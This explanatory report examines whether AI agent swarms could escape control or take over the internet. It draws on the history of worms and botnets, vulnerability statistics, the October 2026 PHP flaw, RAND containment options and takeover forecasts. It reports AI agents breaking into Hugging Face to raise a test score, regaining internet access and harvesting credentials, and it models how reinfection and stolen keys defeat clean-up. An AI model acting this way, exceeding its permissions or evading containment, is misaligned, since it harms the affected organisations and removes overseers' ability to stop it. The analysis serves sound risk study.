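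Self-improvement would directly make a frontier swarm better at planning and hacking, and it could also make escape easier. In a closed loop, agents would run the machines that train their successors and handle the successors' weights every day, so they might not need to break in anywhere to make the first copy. As algorithms become more efficient, a given level of skill also needs fewer chips, so a model as capable as today's best probably won't always need a data centre, though the newest models may.

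The dangers could also combine if a large model directed small ones on hijacked devices, much as GLM-5.2 did. For now, cutting off the large model's server would stop such a network from growing, because the small models can't continue alone. If Anthropic's projection is right, that could stop working within months.

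## What past worms, botnets and outages show about holding the internet

A swarm that could copy itself would still have to keep control of the machines it reached. Since 1988, some programs have spread across the internet in minutes and others have survived on it for years, but none has given anyone control of the internet, partly because of how it is structured.

### No central switch

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that pass on each other's traffic. Organisations such as phone companies, universities and cloud providers each run their own, with separate staff, equipment and rules. The networks rely on two shared systems. Under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), each network sends its neighbours a list of the addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on, so that networks can route traffic to those addresses. The domain name system (DNS) translates names,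 such as those of websites, into numerical addresses.

Even the internet's shared parts are spread out. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, notes that 12 organisations run the root servers at the top of the DNS, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites, and over 600 undersea cables, counting planned ones, carry almost all data between continents. The devices connected to the internet are even more varied, from phones and web servers to cameras and factory controllers.

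Vishal Misra, the Columbia computer scientist who blamed OpenAI's lax security for the Hugging Face incident, finds this reassuring. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* (2026), he argues that the internet has no central point of control and that the diversity of its systems protects it. An attack that works on one kind of router usually fails on another. Numa Dhamani told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible, and expensive, even for AI agents.

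This is a good argument against a single break-in capturing everything. It is weaker against many break-ins at once, because diversity protects mainly by making attackers develop a new attack for each kind of machine, and AI could make that much easier. The lack of a switch also means that defenders can't turn the internet off if they need to.

### A few shared suppliers

Very different organisations often depend on the same software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines grounded flights, and hospitals, banks and government offices lost access to their systems. Ortutay cites the outage as a sign of how much the world depends on a few providers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and nearly all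 the affected machines were running again only after about ten days.

Those machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, says in the CBS News article that a disaster need not involve the whole internet. An attack on a few critical suppliers, power grids or payment systems could be disastrous even if most connected devices kept working.

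Popular apps create the same kind of concentration. Researchers at the security firm Calif used AI models to help build a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) that could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to each victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. WeChat has more than a billion users, and the fact that they share one app may matter much more than the differences between their phones.

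But concentration makes the internet easier to break than to hold. A crashed computer is useless to a botnet, and a supplier that can damage millions of machines with one update can often repair them with another. To keep the machines, a swarm would have to take over the supplier's update system without being noticed and then stop the supplier from taking it back.

### Four infections

The four best-known outbreaks differ widely in how fast they spread and how long they lasted. The counts are estimates, and the Morris worm count is little better than a guess.

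| Outbreak | Machines affected | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000, perhaps a tenth of the internet | A few days | Administrators disconnected machines, removed the worm and fixed the flaws |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | Most of the spread took ten minutes; the worst disruption lasted about a day | Networks blocked its traffic, and owners restarted and patched their servers |
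| Conficker, 2008 | Several million, with some estimates above 10 million | Years | Defenders cut it off from its operators, but many machines stayed infected |
| Mirai, 2016 | About 600,000 at its peak | Months for the original; variants still circulate | Its authors pleaded guilty in 2017, after publishing the code |

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, apparently meant his worm to spread quietly. But it kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too slow to use, so people noticed. Researchers at several universities analyzed the program and circulated fixes within days.

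Slammer spread far faster. It fitted into a single small packet of data, and at first the number of infected servers doubled every 8.5 seconds. Its traffic soon clogged the networks it was spreading through, which slowed it down. Microsoft had released a patch six months before the outbreak. The worm existed only in a server's working memory, so restarting the server removed it, and the patch prevented reinfection.

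Conficker's operators designed it to last. It blocked security updates and checked a changing list of web addresses for new instructions, at first 250 a day and later up to 50,000. A coalition of companies, researchers and domain registries worked out the list in advance and registered or blocked the addresses. The operators lost most of their ability to send instructions, but the infected machines kept checking for them. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected. National clean-up campaigns had not visibly sped up the decline.

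Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a short list of factory passwords. In October 2016, attackers used it to flood Dyn, which handled DNS lookups for many large websites. Many users couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix and other sites for much of the day. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be reinfected within minutes if its owner didn't change the password. In October 2026, the security company Sophos blocked an attempt to install another Mirai variant, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* (2026).

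### Reaching machines and keeping them

A simple model from the study of epidemics explains much of the difference. Suppose each infected machine would infect b others a day if all the vulnerable machines were still clean, and owners clean a fraction c of the infected machines each day. If a cleaned machine can catch the infection again, the infected share of vulnerable machines settles at

1 − c/b

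With b at 0.2 and c at 0.05, the infection levels off at 75% and stays there indefinitely. If owners clean more than a fifth of the infected machines a day, the infection dies out. Mirai roughly fits this version, because restarting a camera removes the malware but doesn't change the password, so the camera can be infected again. If cleaning also makes the machine immune, the infection eventually runs out of hosts however fast it spreads. Slammer fits that version fairly well.

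Neither version is evidence about control. Conficker survived on neglected machines, partly because it did so little that their owners had no reason to act. Its operators hardly used it, apart from some spam and fake antivirus software. A botnet that does visible damage gives owners, internet providers and police a strong reason to remove it. This is a problem for Amodei's scenario, in which a botnet causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage and still persists.

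AI agents could weaken two of the limits that stopped the older programs. Each of those programs had a fixed set of ways to break in, so a patch or a new password shut it out for good. Agents that can find new flaws could get back into a patched machine, so a worm like Slammer could keep reinfecting machines, more as Mirai did. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, when they got back onto the internet. Agents running on the infected machines also wouldn't need to wait for orders, so cutting them off from an operator wouldn't leave them idle as it did Conficker. However, cheap devices can run such agents only very slowly.

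### Twice as many flaws

Whether agents could keep finding ways back in depends on how many software flaws there are and how quickly people fix them. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in the public record of software flaws in 2026 by November 13, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. In June, an international association of security teams expected about 66,000 for the year. Some of the growth comes from two large catalogues adding old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

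The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which shows that most newly found flaws are of little use to them. But if the number of flaws doubles and that share holds, the number exploited also doubles, from about 670 to about 1,400.

The number of exploited flaws doesn't seem to have doubled, at least in the first half of the year. VulnCheck identified nearly 500 in those six months. It identified 884 in all of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). Both totals include older flaws that attackers had only just begun to exploit. But much of the surge in discoveries came after June, and attackers often take months to exploit a flaw, so it's too early to know how many of the new ones they will exploit.

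Flaws found with AI haven't been unusually dangerous so far. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concludes that frontier models are currently more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Defenders have an advantage because a software producer can search its own code before release and fix a flaw for every customer at once. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws that AI had found in one version of its Firefox browser.

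Attackers are exploiting newly published flaws faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But much of the attack code that AI produces is useless. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, found that the most common reason for rejecting a supposed exploit on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no exploit code.

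Some defenders have sped up too. Customers of the security company Synack took an average of 38 days to fix a flaw in 2025, down from 63 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Comparing that average with 80 days is misleading, because 23% of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026 came under attack on or before the day they were published, when a quick fix was no help. A persistent botnet also depends on the slowest owners, not on companies that pay for security testing, so a better average among those companies does little to stop it. Schools, hospitals and water plants can take years to patch their software, as Ortutay notes, and many owners of cheap cameras never do.

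### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October, defenders faced something close to what they had feared. Attackers had AI, and details of serious flaws in software shared by much of the internet leaked early. The software was PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites whose server language is known. In August, researchers at Calif and Wiz, working with OpenAI, had found two flaws that could let an outsider take over a web server without logging in. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that information leaked on October 20, a day before the fixes came out.

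Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that couldn't patch to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia took systems offline as a precaution, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and soon millions.

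Operators upgraded about 4.3 million PHP services on each of October 22 and 23, but the rate then fell sharply. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that nearly a week after the disclosure, 32.5 million services still showed a vulnerable version number and only 11.2 million showed a fixed one. These figures somewhat overstate how many services were vulnerable, because some suppliers fix old versions without changing the version number. But Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of installations were running versions that the PHP developers no longer supported.

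By October 26 no one had reported mass exploitation, though Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* (2026) describes successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers. The most serious known campaign scanned roughly 19,000 firewalls, picked out 240 that might be vulnerable and got into 24, plus one internal server. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* (2026) reports that the attackers had AI tools, though the tools' exact role is unclear. By mid-November there were still only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Others may come to light, since one form of the attack reads passwords from a server's memory and leaves little trace.

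Diversity among servers seems to have helped, much as Misra would predict. The attack depends on how a server arranges its memory, which varies with its PHP version, PHP add-ons and website, so an attack that works on one server rarely works on another without changes.

AI could erode that protection. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026), by the security company Hacktron, describes tests in which frontier models adapted the attack to a new target within hours, while the open-weight models failed to. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow. If each adaptation takes four hours, a thousand agents working around the clock could attack 6,000 servers a day, and would need about 15 years to attack 32.5 million. But it could take far less time, because many servers run identical software and one adaptation might work on thousands of them. The October attackers may have failed partly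 because the models best at this work come with safeguards and monitoring.

The emergency also showed how few people maintain some of the internet's shared software. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. One of its developers had noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, but nobody had yet shown how to attack it, and the team couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software. AI made the team's software safer but also added to its backlog. Since July the team had published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026).

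### Evicting an intruder

Patching a flaw doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* argues that many organisations closed their October cases too early, because stolen passwords and login sessions still work after the fix. The hosting company Zeabur replaced a stolen key during a break-in, but its next scheduled backup captured the new key, and the attacker could read that backup. Replacing every key on every exposed machine is slow and tends to break things, so owners often skip it. Agents that collected credentials as thoroughly as OpenAI's did in July could return to many machines without finding any new flaws.

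Takedowns take less effort. Police or companies seize a botnet's command servers or web addresses, which can disable millions of machines at once without touching any of them. This works when the machines depend on a central point that defenders can find and legally reach. The defenders against Conficker had to coordinate registries in more than 100 countries, and the machines still stayed infected. Convicting the people responsible helps less when the code is public, as it was with Mirai.

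Governments can also cut off whole networks, and many already do so for political reasons. Schneier and Rosson's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) traces the practice from a single shutdown in 2011 to about 2,000 shutdowns 15 years later. A country could use the same controls to isolate infected networks, but it would lose the services that run on them, and the networks would still be infected when it reconnected them.

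Vermeer asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a catastrophically dangerous AI had spread worldwide. One option is to shut the internet down. The large backbone networks could all withdraw their BGP announcements at once, which would make nearly everything unreachable, but most of those networks are probably based outside the United States. Shutting down the DNS root servers looks easier, since nine of the 12 organisations that run them are American and the others are in allied countries. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly.

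Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the most important cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. All of these measures would cause massive economic harm and interfere with hospitals, finance and emergency services. They would contain the AI but not remove it, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

Vermeer also considers exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Data-centre walls might protect the computers inside, but the power grid that people need could fail. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike.

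A third option is to fight the AI with specialised software that either occupies computers the AI could otherwise use or hunts down its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work, partly because the software could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to find chips wherever it could. But nobody has built such a tool, and one capable enough to defeat the AI might itself be hard to control.

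These bleak findings concern an extreme case. Vermeer assumes an AI that could survive without human maintenance and threaten people on a large scale, and leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Those measures would be much more useful against a skilled swarm whose best models need scarce chips, but only if somebody knows where the agents are running and has the authority to switch off the power.

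RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. In a RAND exercise, *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior US security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that shaping an international response depended on correctly identifying who or what was behind the attack. Identifying the source could take time, as it did at OpenAI in July.

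## Forecasts and surveys of when control could be lost

Forecasters disagree by more than 20 years about how much time there is to prepare emergency measures. Some of that disagreement is only apparent, because they are predicting different events: AI that can build its own successor, AI that matches people at all mental work, or the loss of human control. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi distinguishes several more, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point might come well before anyone could see a takeover.

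Even people who follow the field closely get confused about what losing control means. In November, the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon remarked that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean something much milder.

### AI that builds its successor

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he puts the chance at 30% by 2027. These forecasts are about ability, and a company could have that ability for some time and still keep people in the process.

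Clark argues that most AI research doesn't need brilliance. Researchers take a system that works, scale it up, see what breaks and fix it, and agents can already do much of this engineering. He doesn't think AI can invent radically new ideas yet, but it may not have to. His essay, from May 2026, cites only modest signs of creativity, such as 13 solutions from about 700 open problems in mathematics, and AI has made far larger advances in mathematics since then. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped good research ideas after poor experiments, which is a reason not to treat success in mathematics as evidence of research judgment.

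OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI itself judged that it had met its previous target, an automated research intern by September 2026. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that month, treats the new target as a prediction. He writes in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own guess ranges from several months to several years.

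The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind a widely read 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, though the group is urging companies to slow down.

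### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

The project's dates have moved in both directions. *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding. By January 2026 the team had moved that date to the early 2030s and its date for superintelligence to 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

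In August the team changed its forecasting method more than its predicted dates. It had been predicting when coding would be automated from the length of tasks that models can finish, but nobody knew what length would count as full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5. The method estimates how long the extra speed takes to double, then extends the trend to the point where a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

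They changed their forecast in November mainly because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which they take to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November below 4%. They then tried several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
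|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can produce an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
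| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data about Anthropic, much of it self-reported or redacted. At the low end of METR's range, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, roughly what the project assumes for May.

The date in the last row has a different problem. Lifland and colleagues got it from the full model by discarding every simulated future that didn't fit November's estimate. That estimate was very unlikely under the model, so the remaining simulations are unusual and may have matched it for the wrong reasons. The researchers haven't settled on why their model was wrong, and they published quickly because they thought the news was urgent.

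The forecast in the first row is harder to dismiss because it gives 2027 even though it assumes no further acceleration. But it depends on measuring research judgment, the ability that agents have shown least convincingly. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. That lower confidence seems reasonable because the forecast depends so heavily on one company's data.

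### Human-level AI in 2028 or 2050

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By this he means, roughly, an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, The Free Press Journal reports in *'It's Soon'* (2026), but his definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

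In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked outside experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting world events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming it happens this century, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

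The word "every" explains some of the gap with Legg, since one profession that is hard to automate could delay the date by years. It can't explain the gap with the AI Futures Project, whose milestone of beating top experts at virtually all tasks is about as demanding. The project gives that milestone a fair chance of arriving before 2028. Timing may explain a little more, because the panels answered before the summer's break-ins, the autumn's mathematics results and METR's report. But the experts would have to move their date more than two decades earlier to match Lifland and colleagues.

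### A survey from 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers on this subject, by the research group AI Impacts, is now mostly of historical interest. It asked about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that 53% of respondents thought such an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely.

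That slightly overstates the result, because respondents chose between bands of probability and the 53% includes everyone who picked "about even", a band that began at 41%. The question also assumed that AI would be doing the research, so the answers don't predict when anything would happen. And it concerned technology in general, so a respondent could expect a tenfold acceleration without expecting any loss of control.

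The same survey showed that forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same odds for every occupation until 2116. These two milestones should arrive at fairly similar times, so even researchers who knew the technology well didn't have stable views about its timing.

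### Loss of control itself

The most specific warnings come from Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He told an audience in Toronto on November 9 that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He saw "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months", though he expects much of the risk to come later.

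His numbers apply to different events and conditions, which the headlines tend to drop.

| When he gave it | Event | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 4% in one year, 15% in three | All things considered |
| November 2026 | AI takeover, no date given | "Something like a coin flip" | Companies build AI as fast and easily as they can |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | About one in three | No slowdown |
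| November 2026 | Loss of control within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Higher if companies go at full speed |

The September figures imply a rising danger. A steady 4% a year would add up to about 12% over three years, so 15% means roughly 6% in each of the second and third years. The last two rows come from an interview quoted by thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. "Nearer 10% than 1%" doesn't necessarily mean that the estimate has more than doubled since September, because 4% is already nearer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms.

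Christiano did say he had become more worried. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he had in two months raised his estimate of the probability of a sustained acceleration of AI progress from 50% to about two thirds, with low confidence. He gave two reasons in the interview, both about speed: AI's results in mathematics and computer science, and the findings from Anthropic and METR.

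Christiano relies heavily on the attack on Hugging Face to argue that rapid AI progress could lead to a takeover. In the summary by Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, the agents followed almost the path that a takeover attempt would, but they didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully. Those are large gaps between the July attack and a takeover attempt, since the agents were only after a test score. Christiano argues that as models improve, training that rewards high scores could produce both of the missing traits. The incident makes that more plausible but doesn't show how likely it is.

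Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, repeated Christiano's warning before a summit in Dublin. Freedom Bunker's *“That’s Terrifying”: Godfather Of AI Takes 18-Month Warning To EU Leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had been telling people AI might become smarter than them within 10 years, but Christiano's lectures suggested 18 months, "and that's terrifying". Both estimates are for when AI might become smarter than people, which Hinton considers dangerous because an intelligent system's goals need not match people's.

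Some newspapers confused Hinton with Christiano. The Bulgarian paper 24 Chasa first attributes the three-year warning to Hinton, although the quotations further down trace it to Christiano. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026) has a similar headline, but the article attributes the warning correctly. Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, reports Hinton's warning that humanity could be toast if people can't control AI. A reader of several such stories might count two independent forecasts, when Christiano made the forecast and Hinton was alarmed by it.

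Other worried researchers expect more time. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face transcripts, put the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at 35% to 40%, according to a summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). In August he thought full automation of AI research might come in 2030 or 2031.

These sources contain no forecast or probability of humans losing control of the internet. Agents could control millions of machines without ruling anything, and AI systems could gain power over governments while the internet kept working normally. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months concerns the internet, but it covers only when agents would have the ability, not when control would be lost.

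### Who has been right so far

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed it by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

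*AI 2027*, by contrast, at first overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%, which is still a good result for such an aggressive scenario. Christiano told Patel that his most obvious mistake had been expecting slower progress. According to Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano's timelines in 2023 were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse still listed him among those who expected a gradual ramp-up.

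This record is a good reason to give less weight to the 2047 and 2050 medians, but a much weaker reason to believe anyone's odds of a takeover. People who forecast benchmarks find out within months whether they were right and can correct themselves, but nobody has ever had that feedback about a takeover. If one forecaster puts the chance of a takeover at 4% a year and another at 0.1%, the first thinks a year without one is 96% likely and the second thinks it is 99.9% likely, so such a year barely helps show which of them is right.

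A takeover also depends on factors that a capability forecaster may not understand, such as the agents' goals, router security, how quickly network operators respond and whether governments intervene. Someone could therefore predict every benchmark score correctly and still misjudge the risk of a takeover. Superforecasters' failure to predict AI revenue likewise doesn't show that they are wrong about catastrophe, where knowledge of institutions may matter more.

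### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't think such odds can guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a sound probability needs either comparable past events or a well-tested theory, and that AI catastrophe has neither, which leaves only personal judgment expressed as a number. Christiano largely agrees that the numbers rest on personal judgment. He told his audience that he had no quantitative model and no class of similar events to draw on. He still thinks a subjective estimate is worth giving, because it tells people roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

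Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will be transformative in the way electricity was, over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable AI system can still do little harm if people restrict its permissions, monitor it and keep the means to stop it.

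This is a strong argument against forecasts that go directly from a clever model to a changed world, but it works less well for a swarm. Agents can break into a hospital's servers without the hospital first adopting AI, as it would have to do before using AI to treat patients. Slow adoption may even favour the attackers, since hospitals would also be slow to install patches and buy better defences. And AI companies, where the self-improvement loop would run, adopt new technology about as fast as anyone.

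Their case for ordinary controls is stronger. The July attack partly supports it, though it showed that a leading company may leave such controls off. Narayanan argued the sceptical side against Kokotajlo in Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), where Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance that AI kills everyone and a 70% chance of some kind of catastrophe. Two years of faster progress haven't settled that dispute, because the two sides disagree mostly about what happens after AI becomes capable.

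Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a related complaint, drawing on experience of environmental debates. It argues that people should examine the actual pathways to disaster, which usually closely resemble older risks with familiar remedies. It finds little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software needn't be autonomous to do terrible damage.

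Jonathan Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette that anyone with a firm timetable for AI strikes him as "deluded or selling something". He also said that some of the most aggressive predictions of 10 or 15 years ago have come true. He used to favour launching new technology and fixing problems as they appeared, an attitude he credits with giving the world the internet, but he is much less sure of it for AI.

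### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

It is fair to suspect a sales motive when an AI company warns of its product's frightening power, because the warning also advertises the product. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was urging a pause while preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion. The Hindustan Times asked what market leader wouldn't want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, though it also pointed out that Anthropic had asked only for the option to slow or pause. Breakthrough Journal mentions another theory, that the companies want an excuse to cut their enormous spending. Outside critics have interests too. Infobae cites Gizmodo's observation that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do it, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to treat this as the whole explanation.

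These motives could explain why a company exaggerates how soon its AI will be powerful, though Todd's scoring suggests that company leaders have exaggerated only slightly. The motives explain less well why Anthropic's leaders worried about uncontrolled AI for years before they had a product to protect. That early worry is the Hindustan Times' main reason for thinking them sincere.

Resignations are harder to explain as marketing. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* reports that Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the companies play down how powerful their AI is. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also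 quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken".

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", which ends about six years earlier.

People who give up a job over a warning are probably sincere, but they can still be wrong. Coxon and Hubinger know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but that doesn't help them predict how a conflict between AI agents and the world's network operators would end. Company ties may also make warnings milder. When Christiano joined the OpenAI board, he wrote that he held no OpenAI equity, but several readers thought the appointment had already softened his tone.
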